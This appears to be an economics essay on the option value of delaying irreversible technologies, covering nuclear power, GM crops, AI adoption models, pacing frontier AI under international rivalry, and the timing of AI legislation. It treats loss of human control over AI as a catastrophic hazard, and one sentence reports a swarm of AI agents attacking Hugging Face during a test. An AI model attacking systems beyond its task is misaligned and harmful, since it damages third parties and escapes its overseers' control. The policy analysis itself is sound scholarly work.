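Quasi-option value would not have justified Germany's nuclear phase-out. In March 2011, the government suspended its plans to extend the reactors' lives and took eight of the older ones offline for testing, which was an inexpensive way to learn more before deciding. But by May it had decided to close all of them permanently, and the last three shut down in April 2023. Permanent closure was the irreversible step, because rebuilding a dismantled reactor is expensive. Japan paused its reactors at great expense, but it kept many of them operable and began restarting them in 2015 under new safety rules. Keeping options open would have meant something like Japan's policy, with a much shorter pause.

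Genetically modified crops are a harder case, because keeping a crop off the market does preserve an option. Farmers can always plant it later, while genes that have spread may be impossible to recall. The table above shows that this can justify a delay if better information will come soon or the suspected harm is large. A delay of more than ten years with no date for an answer is much harder to justify. The European governments that blocked approvals said they needed more information, but Wesseler and colleagues found in 2004 that the threshold per person was still very small, much as earlier work had found for 1995.

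Under the European Commission's 2000 guidelines on the precautionary principle, regulators should examine the costs of acting and of not acting, and review each measure as the science develops. The fault lies mainly with regulators who did neither, but partly with how economists apply option value. By Wesseler's formula, waiting can be the better choice because farm profits are unsteady, even if nobody is studying the harm. An agency that wants to delay can always find some uncertainty to put into the formula, so it should have to name the study that would change its mind and the date when the results are due.

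Courts have also kept precautions in place. The Philippines approved Golden Rice for commercial planting in 2021, but in 2024 its Court of Appeals revoked the permit until government agencies provided proof of safety. This is the burden of proof in the Wingspread statement, and it does not account for the children who go without vitamin A in the meantime.

European law is beginning to change for gene-edited crops, whose own genes breeders alter at chosen places. In 2018, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these crops fall under the same rules as older genetically modified ones. The Commission proposed lighter rules in 2023, and negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed on a text in December 2025. The text exempts plants from most of the old requirements if conventional breeding could have produced the same changes. Other gene-edited plants stay under the old rules, as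 do any edited to tolerate herbicides or produce insecticide. Bt maize and Golden Rice, which carry genes from other species, also stay under the old rules. Farmers outside Europe have grown Bt maize since 1996, so regulators have far more experience with it than with most of the plants the new text exempts.

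## Adopting AI while its harms are unknown

Regulators can judge Bt maize by decades of harvests, but a new AI system has no such record, and if a government keeps it off the market, part of that record may never exist. Whether delay makes sense depends on how people would discover a harm and whether they could then stop using the system. Economists who model AI adoption give conflicting advice largely because they make different assumptions about these two points.

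### Four cases

Suppose a government can allow a new technology now or one period later. There are two periods and, for simplicity, no discounting. The technology has an 80 percent chance of being good and yielding 1 per period, and a 20 percent chance of being harmful and yielding −3 per period. On average it yields 0.2 per period.

The government may learn how harmful the technology is after the first period. It may learn this just by waiting, or only by using the technology. It may or may not be able to withdraw the technology afterward.

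| How the news comes | Can the government withdraw it? | Allow now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| With time | No | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| With time | Yes | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Only from use | No | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Only from use | Yes | 1.0 | 0.2 |

If the government allows the technology now and can't withdraw it, it gets an average of 0.2 in each of the two periods. If it can withdraw the technology, it gets 0.2 in the first period and 0.8 in the second, because it then keeps the technology only if it is good. Waiting gives nothing in the first period. In the second, it gives 0.8 if the government has learned whether the technology is good, but only 0.2 if it hasn't.

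Waiting is therefore better in only one of the four cases, when news comes with time and adoption is irreversible. The quasi-option value of waiting is 0.6 whenever news comes with time, but a government that can withdraw the technology can act on the news without having waited. When news comes only from using the technology, waiting has no quasi-option value.

Now suppose the harmful result is −5 instead of −3, so the average is −0.2 per period. If the government can learn about the harm only through use and can't withdraw the technology, allowing it loses 0.4 on average over two periods, and refusing it loses nothing. The government should refuse because the expected harm is larger than the expected benefit, not to keep an option open.

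Expected harm also changes the answer when information arrives with time and the government can withdraw the technology. The government should then wait, because waiting is worth 0.8 and allowing the technology now is worth 0.6. The difference is the average loss in the first period. If information comes only from use and withdrawal is possible, the government should still allow the technology, because first-period use loses 0.2 on average but yields information worth 0.8.

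### Learning as time passes

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn about the danger simply because time passes. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. The new technology may bring a disaster, in which it turns out to have harmful uses in every sector that has adopted it. Some of those sectors can then go back to the old technology, but others are stuck. The damage in a stuck sector is proportional to the quality of the new technology, since people can do more harm with a more capable system.

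Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If one is, it has the same chance of striking each year until it does. Each year without a disaster therefore makes people a little less worried and lowers the hazard, which is the chance that a disaster happens in a given year if none has happened yet.

If the new technology suits all sectors equally well, a sector should adopt it when

N − O > h × s × [O/(r − g_O) + (d − 1)N/(r − g_N)].

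N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and the old technology, and g_N and g_O are their growth rates. The hazard is h, the chance of being stuck after a disaster is s, the yearly damage is d times N, and the discount rate is r. The left side is the extra output from using the new technology this year. The right side is the chance of getting stuck this year, multiplied by the resulting loss. That loss is all future output from the old technology, plus the damage in excess of the new technology's output.

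In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the discount rate is 4 percent and the old technology grows by 2 percent a year. Damage ranges from one to five times output, depending on the sector, and half of the sectors using the new technology would be stuck with it. There is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if so, it takes 20 years on average to arrive, so the hazard starts at 1 percent a year. The table shows the adoption their formula implies if no disaster happens.

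| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors using the new technology, if it grows 2.6% a year | If it grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Sectors where a disaster would do the least damage adopt first, so society gets some benefit while it learns. Adoption then accelerates, because each halving of the chance of a disaster roughly doubles the damage that society can risk, whether the chance falls from 16 to 8 percent or from 4 to 2.

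Full adoption takes a little over 40 years with the slower-growing technology and almost 60 with the faster one. The faster one takes longer partly because damage grows along with the technology. At a discount rate of 4 percent, a yearly loss that starts at 1 has a present value of about 71 if it grows by 2.6 percent a year and 500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. Most of the benefits of a fast-growing technology also lie far in the future, so delaying adoption by a few years loses only a small share of them.

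The result holds only when the damage is large. Acemoglu and Lensman find that faster growth calls for faster adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the new technology's output.

It is also sensitive to the discount rate, which in the example is barely above the growth rate of 3.8 percent. With a discount rate of 5 percent and no other changes, the formula gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one, which reverses the order. This is consistent with the theorem, which says that faster growth slows adoption only after some date. At 5 percent, every sector has adopted the faster technology before that slowing matters.

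The initial delay is also long because Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the two technologies start out equally good, so early adopters gain almost nothing. If the new technology were more than 25 percent better from the start, the least vulnerable sectors should adopt it at once. They arrived at the 20 percent chance of disaster by doubling a survey's median estimate of existential risk from AI, to allow for lesser disasters. They warn that all these values are hugely uncertain.

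In this model, unregulated firms adopt too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt in the wrong order. Disinformation could be disastrous for a democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so the platform might be among the first to use AI to produce it. A tax on using the technology can correct this if the government sets a separate rate for each sector. A uniform tax delays adoption in every sector but can't change the order. The government can also change the order by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date.

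The assumption about learning is harder to accept. No sector adopts the slower-growing technology for the first 18 years, yet the estimated chance of a disaster falls from 20 to 9 percent because none has happened. A technology that nobody uses can hardly cause mass unemployment, so the absence of mass unemployment in those years would be poor evidence of safety. Acemoglu and Lensman reply that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. That is plausible for cyberattacks, which researchers can attempt in a laboratory, but less so for most of the other harms Acemoglu and Lensman list.

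### Learning from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) assumes the opposite. In his two-period model, a regulator chooses what share of possible users may use AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this equals that share, rising from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

Suppose first that the regulator can reverse adoption. Let B be the benefit per period, D the damage if AI is harmful, p the probability that it is, and β the discount factor. Allowing AI now gives B − pD in the first period. In the second, the regulator keeps it only if it is harmless, which is worth β(1 − p)B today. The total is positive if

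p < (1 + β)B/(D + βB).

The January 2024 draft prints a minus sign in the denominator, but its derivation gives a plus. In the four-case example, B is 1, D is 4 and β is 1, so the regulator should allow the technology if the chance of harm is below 40 percent. Without the prospect of learning, the limit would be 25 percent. Learning from use can therefore justify adoption even when the regulator expects a net loss at first.

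If adoption is irreversible, a larger trial is more likely to reveal harm but leaves more people stuck with it. With a harmful result of −3 and a share x of users in the first period, the expected total is

0.2 + 0.8x − 0.6x².

This is 0.2 if nobody uses the technology in the first period, 0.4 if everybody does, and highest, at 0.47, if two-thirds do. The regulator then extends the technology to everyone else unless harm has appeared. A regulator who would otherwise have allowed it everywhere becomes more cautious, because what she learns from some users can protect the rest.

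The chance to learn from a trial may make a pessimistic regulator bolder. If the harmful result is −4.5, the average is −0.1 per period, and she would refuse if she could not learn. But a trial on 44 percent of users has an expected total of 0.08, so it is worth running. If the harmful result is −5, any trial large enough to be informative would do too much expected harm to be worth running, so she should refuse.

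*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, concludes that there is no reason to delay adoption if people can learn about harms only in the real world. His model supports this when adoption is reversible, but when it is irreversible, the model implies that an optimistic regulator should hold some of it back.

Gans also finds that preparing for harm can weaken the case for early adoption. When adoption is reversible, learning from use is valuable because it lets the regulator avoid later damage. In the four-case example, this learning is worth 0.6. If better cybersecurity or support for displaced workers changed the harmful result from −3 to −1, the learning would be worth only 0.2. AI would have a higher expected value overall, but there would be less reason to adopt it early to learn about its effects.

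### Testing instead of waiting

Adopting AI only in part, to learn from that part before deciding on the rest, is a third option besides waiting and adopting fully. *Testing Value vs Waiting Value in Environmental Decisions under Uncertainty* (Attanasi and Montesano, 2010) defines a separate value for this option. The waiting value is the gain from information that may arrive by itself, and the testing value is the further gain from information that development produces. Their sum is the total value of learning. In Gans's irreversible case, no information arrives by itself, so the waiting value is zero and the testing value is 0.07, the difference in value between a two-thirds trial and full adoption.

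Attanasi and Montesano show that testing can save land, even though it requires developing some. Suppose that keeping a tract wild this period yields 0.3 less than developing it. Next period, wild land is equally likely to be worth 1 more than developed land or 2 less, and there is an even chance that the owner will learn which without testing. She would benefit from keeping the land only if the news arrived and was good, which gives an average gain of 0.25. That is less than 0.3, so she should develop everything now.

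Her best choice changes if development also produces news. Suppose each tenth of the tract she develops raises the chance of news by 5 percentage points. She should then develop 60 percent and keep 40 percent wild, whereas before she would have kept nothing. The chance of news is then 80 percent, and the expected gain on the wild part is 0.04.

How much people can learn from a small test matters more than any other assumption here. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) model beta testing, in which a developer first releases a system to a limited group of users. A test on n users has a (n/κ)^α chance of yielding useful information, where κ is the number of users that guarantees it and a lower α means that small tests are more informative. If κ is 10 percent of the population, a test on 1 percent has a 32 percent chance of yielding useful information when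 α is 0.5, and a 79 percent chance when α is 0.1.

A test on 1 percent of users that was sure to reveal the truth would be worth 0.80 in the irreversible case with a harmful result of −3, compared with 0.47 for Gans's best trial. It would be worth 0.79 if the harmful result were −5. The regulator who refused the technology on expected harm alone should then test it instead. *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024) similarly recommends that policymakers run more small-scale experiments rather than pause development.

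Gans observes that laboratory tests may detect AI's direct effects but miss those that appear after people adjust to it. In schools, generative AI could make students harder to assess and less motivated at first but give them new ways to learn over the longer term, so a month-long test in one class would not settle whether it helps them. A social media algorithm might seem harmless in a short test but change how people behave once everyone uses it.

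Guerreiro and colleagues recommend approval in two stages. The regulator first decides whether to allow a system immediately or require a beta test. After a test, it decides whether to allow wide release. They prefer this to a tax on harm because developers may be more optimistic than everyone else. A developer who expects no harm expects to pay no tax, so the tax gives her no reason to test, and the regulator can't correct for her optimism without knowing what she believes. More than 50 financial regulators have adopted a similar procedure, the "sandbox", in which firms try products on limited numbers of customers, since Britain introduced it in 2015.

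### A limit on the speed of scaling

Real regulators will learn from both time and use, and they rarely know how much a company already knows. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models all of this. In each period, a firm chooses how far to scale up a technology, and it can't scale back down. Society gains from greater scale if the technology is good and loses if it is bad. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and it puts more weight on gains relative to losses than society does.

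In their model, the two kinds of learning can depend on each other. Some side effects may appear only when many people have used a technology for a long time. A large one-month trial and a small ten-year trial could both miss them.

Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit. The regulator works out how far she would scale the technology in each period if she controlled it herself and had only her own information. She sets that level as a cap and revises it as news arrives. The firm may stay below the cap and pays no tax for reaching it. In Gans's irreversible example, the regulator would cap use at two-thirds in the first period. She would lift the cap in the second period if no harm had appeared, and otherwise leave it unchanged.

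Their first theorem is that no other combination of caps, taxes and subsidies has a better worst case than the speed limit, across everything the firm may know and all the ways its preferences may differ from society's within the limits above. If the firm knows nothing that the regulator doesn't, society can do no better than if she steered the technology herself, so no policy can guarantee more than that. The rest of the proof shows that the speed limit never gives society less.

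If the firm goes as fast as the cap allows, society gets what the regulator would have chosen. If it goes more slowly, it must have seen bad news or expect to learn something by waiting. Suppose the firm bears only half of society's losses, so it loses 1.5 per period from a harmful technology while society loses 3, and both gain 1 from a good one. Over a single period, the firm wants to stop when the chance of harm is above 40 percent, and society wants to stop when it is above 25 percent. Whenever this firm chooses to stop, society would want it to stop too, so the regulator only needs to keep it from going too fast. Most of the proof extends this reasoning to many periods, in which stopping early also keeps options open.

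Several policies may have the same worst-case guarantee, but the second theorem shows that when the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace. Any other policy with the guarantee must impose the same cap and let the firm reach it without a net penalty. Unlike the speed limit, it could, for example, charge the firm less as it approaches the cap. Such a discount encourages the firm to keep scaling when its private information gives it reason to stop. The regulator would later do better by removing the discount, and a firm that foresaw this would change its behavior in advance.

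These results are strong, but a worst-case guarantee can mean giving up much of the benefit of AI. A firm with private proof that its system is safe still has to obey the cap until the regulator learns the same thing. If she expects more harm than benefit and can't learn safely, the cap may be zero, which is a ban. The theorems also cover only a single firm, not what happens when a rival isn't subject to the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the results still hold if slower scaling also gives safety research more time. They leave open where the cap should be, who should set it and how to enforce it.

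### Testing and use in 2025 and 2026

In 2023, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo, writing in June 2026, call this premature in hindsight. They think that more powerful systems have not caused significant harm, and that continued scaling has taught people a lot about the benefits and dangers. They offer no evidence for this judgment, and their theorems don't depend on it.

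Even if they are right, researchers can't tell from those years whether people learned about AI's harms through the passage of time or through using AI. Use grew as time passed, so an absence of disasters is consistent with both Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption and Gans's. To distinguish between the two, researchers would have to look at how particular harms were discovered.

Developers have defended both routes. In a 2025 interview that Guerreiro and colleagues quote, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he expected serious problems with cybersecurity and biology. He said the only way to address such risks was to "ship product and learn". In April 2026, OpenAI's competitor Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of its Claude Mythos model. Guerreiro and colleagues describe the release as designed to learn about risks before wider deployment. They recall that when they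 first presented their paper, many people found it implausible that a firm would limit a release for that purpose.

Project Glasswing is good evidence that a developer will sometimes voluntarily test on a limited group of users. It is weaker evidence of how much such tests find, because a restricted release can reveal only the harms that its chosen users encounter. Altman's statement is even weaker evidence, because his company earns money by shipping products.

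A record of known harms would be a better test of the models. For each harm, it would state whether the developer found it before wide release, how many people were using the system when it was found, and whether withdrawing the system stopped the harm. If most harms appeared in small tests, regulators could require those tests and lose little by the delay. But if most appeared only after millions of people had used a system, a ban on wide use would also prevent regulators from discovering them, and the best policy would depend on how many of those people could still stop using the system.

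## Slowing frontier AI when a rival may catch up

Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit applies to a single firm, but companies in at least two countries are competing to build frontier AI, the most capable systems. If one holds back, another may take the irreversible step instead.

### The proposals of 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to control the pace of automated AI research. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they wanted tools that would make it possible to slow down, but did not ask for a pause. They wanted these tools because every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

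In August, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the US government:

- a temporary pause, for example by making companies use all their computing power to serve customers
- minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research
- a rule that only AI models at least nine months old may help with AI research
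- a cap on the risk each company creates, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as judged by outside assessors.

The group thinks the risk cap would be best if regulators could carry it out well, but it would also need the most preparation.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI was starting to help build its own successors, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because people would have learned too little about dangerous AI from the models of that time. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

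By early December, companies had taken only small steps. Anthropic had postponed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Smaller experiments continued, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A few hours after Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass humans. Google had released four new frontier models since mid-October, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlines legislation to slow the whole industry but still rejects a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

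### An option that expires

Only a country or company that is ahead can slow down without falling behind its rivals. It loses that option if a rival catches up, and this possibility makes waiting less valuable.

In the factory example, building at once was worth $600, and waiting a year for news about the price was worth $773. Suppose a competitor may take the whole market during that year. If the chance is 10 percent, waiting is worth 0.9 × 773, or $696, so the firm should still wait. If the chance is above about 22 percent, the firm should build at once, even though the news would be just as useful.

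For a single AI company, the option expires quickly. Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Since 2025, OpenAI's safety rules have let the company relax its own requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar protections (Rodriguez, 2026, *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*). Companies could agree to slow down together, but Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that US antitrust law may treat this as an agreement to restrict output.

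The United States as a whole has more time. The AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US development halted. This implies that China would advance at roughly half the previous US pace, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reaches a similar conclusion. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. Leading US companies have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, according to one estimate ChinaTalk cites. Chinese companies recover about half of that through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If US companies slowed down, Chinese companies would have less to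 copy.

The evidence for these figures is thin, and they would not matter if a rival stole the trained model, because the leader would lose its lead at once whether or not it had slowed down. Delay could even preserve more of the lead if companies use the time to improve their security.

### The danger of standing still

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can promise to limit both the danger from AI and the delay in developing it. In the model, a company divides its computing power among customers, research to make AI more capable, and safety research. The danger is an irreversible loss of human control over AI.

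The hazard at any moment is

(h + kv) × e^(−S).

Here h is the state hazard, the monthly danger of having the current model in the world. The step hazard, kv, is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, where v is the speed of the advance and k is the danger per unit of capability gained. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves both hazards.

During a pause, v is zero, so there is no step hazard. The state hazard continues, because the existing model is still in use and could escape control in any month. If the company slows down without pausing, it still takes every step, so the total step hazard is unchanged, but the state hazard lasts for more months.

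Slowing down can therefore be harmful if nobody learns anything. In Gan's main scenario, if safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares of computing power like those in the second option raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making companies use older models for research raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the delay it adds comes late, when the state hazard is highest.

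### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

The scenario begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top human experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months. A rival would need 12 months to catch up, so the company can reach each level of capability up to 12 months later than it would at full speed, which gives it 30 months in all.

The regulator also caps the hazard at 0.0492 a month, which is about a 4.8 percent chance of catastrophe each month for three companies together. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 2.82 a month, which would leave about a 6 percent chance of getting through a month without catastrophe.

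The final hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety researchers have to halve it about 5.8 times. Even with all the company's computing power, each halving takes 2.9 months, so they need at least 17.2 months. If safety research is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) times as productive as Gan assumes, this will take more than 30 months, and no policy can keep both promises.

This minimum leaves no computing power for building the stronger models, so a real policy needs more productive research. Gan proposes that the company spend the first year entirely on safety research and then follow its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the company can develop new models at the original speed with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research.

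Both promises hold under this policy if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services and get no service for the first 30 months.

If the regulator can rule out low productivity, cheaper policies are possible.

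| Policy | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Catastrophe risk at the assumed productivity | Five-year services lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 months of safety research, then 40% of computing power to safety | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |
| 12 months of safety research, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |

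### How far to trust the numbers

Gan stresses that all of these figures rest on judgments. The 75 percent comes from the AI Futures Project, which offered it as an example and admitted it was highly uncertain. The group also guessed that regulation could reduce the risk to about 40 percent. Gan treats this reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause, which implies that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, a rate nobody has measured.

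Gan also cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the danger are much lower, at 5 to 10 percent. In the model, a lower estimate doesn't change the productivity needed if the regulator lowers the ceiling in proportion. But if the full-speed risk is 10 percent and the ceiling stays the same, the final hazard is only about 4.4 times the ceiling, and safety researchers need at least 6 months instead of 17.

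The assumption that early lessons remain useful matters just as much. If half of what researchers learn loses its value as models advance, a company that does safety research first needs that research to be more productive than Gan assumes. Amodei's comparison with bacteria suggests a real possibility that early lessons will lose value in this way.

The ceiling also limits total risk less than it seems to, since a hazard at the ceiling for all 30 months would add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk under Gan's policy is much lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of that time.

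If safety research is half as productive as assumed, a rule that slows development just enough to stay within the ceiling uses up 25 months of lead instead of 12. The regulator would then have to break one of the promises, probably under pressure from a rival about to catch up.

### When to use the lead

Even if a country can afford a year of delay, it still has to decide when to use it. Gan values a month of pause at

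mA − w,

where m is the safety knowledge gained in the month, A is the total hazard still ahead and w is the hazard of the current model. At the start of the scenario, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or about 0.117. The pause is worthwhile because the current model is fairly safe and most of the danger lies ahead. With ordinary safety research, the value turns negative shortly before month 16. By then the current model is dangerous, and there is less hazard left for new knowledge to reduce.

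*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Nick Bostrom, 2026) gives a reason to wait before pausing. In its multi-phase model, as Gan describes it, a later pause can be worth more because researchers learn more from stronger systems. The AI Futures Project also thinks that time late in the process is the most valuable, since AI by then could help with safety research.

Gan tests this by letting the productivity of safety research triple as models improve. Pausing at the start is still best unless half of the early knowledge also loses its value along the way. In that case, it is best to wait until about month 9. A 12-month pause starting then lowers the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points, compared with 44.8 for one that starts immediately.

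That gain is small, and a late pause is hard to time. In the scenario, three-quarters of the danger from going at full speed falls in the last three months, so a regulator who planned a late pause and acted two months too late could miss most of the benefit. The government might also change its mind before then. But if a country will get only one pause, using it on models too weak for researchers to learn much from would waste the lead. Gan's results favor an early pause only once AI can automate software engineering. Members of the AI Futures Project give median estimates for this between 2027 and 2030.

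Bostrom also warns about a computing overhang. If companies keep adding computers during a pause, they may advance dangerously fast when it ends. In Gan's scenario, moving faster afterward helps because the company spends less time with each dangerous model. A 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if nobody learns anything. This assumes that moving twice as fast only doubles the step hazard per month. If haste causes additional mistakes, the overhang could make the pause harmful.

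### The fear of being second

Gan treats the rival as a fixed deadline, but in a real race each side responds to the other. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026; first appeared December 2025) models two sides racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, which can do any intellectual task that people can.

Let V be the value of the AI if it is safe, π the chance that it is safe, I the cost of deploying it and D the damage to each side if it is unsafe. The side that deploys second gets a share S of the value. The payoffs are

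First: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Second: SπV − (1 − π)D.

The expected damage is the same in both, so it cancels when a side compares them. Being first is better whenever (1 − 2S)πV exceeds I, no matter how large the catastrophe.

Suppose V is 100, I is 10, D is 200 and the second side gets nothing. The table shows the payoffs if one side deploys now, when the AI has a 50 percent chance of being safe, or later, when it has a 90 percent chance.

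| Chance that the AI is safe | First side | Second side | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −60 | −100 | −160 |
| 90% | 60 | −20 | 40 |

If each side is equally likely to be first, an agreement by both to wait raises each side's expected payoff from −80 to 20. But a side that expects its rival to deploy now would rather deploy first and lose 60 than come second and lose 100. Each side therefore deploys, although both would gain if both waited.

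With a 50 percent chance of safety, each side wants to be first once V exceeds 20, but the first side to deploy gets a positive payoff only if V exceeds 220. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If the damage were ten times as large, the upper limit would rise to 2,020 and the lower limit would stay at 20.

The result depends on comparing only first place with second place, which leaves out the possibility that neither side deploys. Suppose that outcome is worth 0, and a side that holds back thinks its rival will deploy with probability q. Holding back is then worth −100q, which is better than the −60 from deploying if q is below 60 percent. If the damage is ten times as large, holding back is better if q is below 96 percent. So a larger catastrophe does discourage deployment, unless each side is almost certain that the other will deploy.

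Tan defends the assumption by arguing that the race is already under way, so each side should expect the other to continue. He contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from unsafe AI outweighs the advantage of being first. The two models describe different beliefs about the rival. The strongest argument for inspections is that evidence of a rival slowing down could move a country from the beliefs in Tan's model to those in the other.

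Tan assumes the sides are equally capable and suffer equally from a catastrophe. He also discusses a case where each side thinks its own AI would be safer than its rival's. If one side puts its own chance of success at 50 percent and its rival's at 40, its incentive to deploy first grows by 0.1 × 200, or 20. In this case, greater damage makes the race worse. Amodei acknowledges a related tension at Anthropic, which believes that leading gives it more influence over other companies but also speeds up the field.

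Several changes to the payoffs would remove the result:

- **Liability:** The first side could have to pay a penalty if its AI proves unsafe. Here the penalty would have to be 400, or 2D, for it to wait until deployment benefits both sides together. Tan concedes that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe as collateral, but a smaller penalty would still discourage some early deployment.
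- **Sharing the prize:** If the second side received about 48 percent of the value, neither side would deploy before it was good for both together. At 50 percent, there would be no advantage in being first.
- **Verification:** A side that knows its rival is far behind can take its time. But if it learns that the rival is about to finish, it may rush to deploy first, so Tan recommends combining verification with prize-sharing.

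Of these, prize-sharing fits the problem best, since it removes the fear of coming second. It is also the hardest to believe in, because a country that expects AI to give its rival lasting military dominance has little reason to trust a promise to share the gains afterward.

### What delay costs

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If advanced AI would bring similar cures, any delay means some people will die before those cures arrive, and that loss is irreversible. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, also lists faster economic growth and new technologies among the benefits that a slowdown could postpone.

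As a first estimate, if future benefits are discounted at 4 percent a year, delaying all the benefits of advanced AI by a year is worthwhile if it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than 4 percent of its current level. If that chance is 25 percent, it has to rise above only 26 percent. In the AI Futures Project's example, regulation raises it to 60 percent, so the delay is easily worthwhile. But if the chance is already 95 percent, it has to rise above 98.8 percent, which means the delay must remove about three-quarters of the remaining risk.

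The answer also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom's subtitle is *Mundane Considerations for Existing People*, and delay is very harmful to some of those people. Suppose a patient has a 20 percent chance of dying within the year from something that advanced AI would cure. For her, a year's delay is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by more than a quarter of its current value, for example from 25 percent to more than 31 percent. If the chance is already 95 percent, no improvement could be large enough. Someone who also cares about future generations would accept a longer delay, because a year's delay would do those generations little harm, while a permanent catastrophe would take everything from them.

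These sums overstate the cost of the milder proposals, which postpone only the further benefits of stronger models. People could keep using existing AI, and Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* argues that it could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped. The AI Futures Project suggests reserving 70 percent of computing power for customers, which would protect the benefits of existing AI. Gan's safest policy would interrupt those benefits by cutting off customers for two and a half years.

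In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are unsure whether the benefits of slowing down outweigh the harms, partly because governments may regulate badly. They recommend preparing now, for example by developing ways to verify agreements between countries that don't trust each other, and slowing the riskiest research only if it crosses a threshold set in advance. Danny Sawyer, a Google employee, signed the July statement for a similar reason. He thinks that slowing AI could do more harm than good, but that a plan is better than a panicked response to a crisis. Preparation is worthwhile even on this view, because without it a government that later decided to slow down might use up much of its lead working out how.

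## Passing AI laws now or later

A government that prepares to slow AI down must also decide how much of that preparation to write into law and when. The same reasoning about keeping options open can support early or late legislation, depending on whether the technology or the law is harder to undo.

### Two irreversible steps

*The Value of Waiting* (Rinehart, 2025), published by the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, makes the clearest argument for waiting. Rinehart argues that regulators hold a real option, because they can act now or keep their authority in reserve until they know more. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) made the same case to the White House's science office. It wants the government to rely on existing laws against fraud, discrimination and unsafe products while gathering evidence, arguing that new mandates would impose "irreversible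 regulatory costs".

This argument assumes that a law is hard to undo, that useful information will arrive without it, that existing law will limit the damage in the meantime, and that the legislature can still act later. Rinehart mainly defends the claim about existing law. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents that bear on AI, in addition to court cases and the powers of consumer-protection agencies. He doesn't discuss how often legislatures repeal laws, or how reliably they pass them when the need becomes clear.

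Advocates of early rules see deployment as the irreversible step. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warned that if AI's capabilities leap ahead, waiting for stronger evidence could "make mitigation impossible". Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects "observe and mitigate" for severe harms. That paper is about developers' safeguards, but its reasoning applies equally to laws.

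### A law that breaks even

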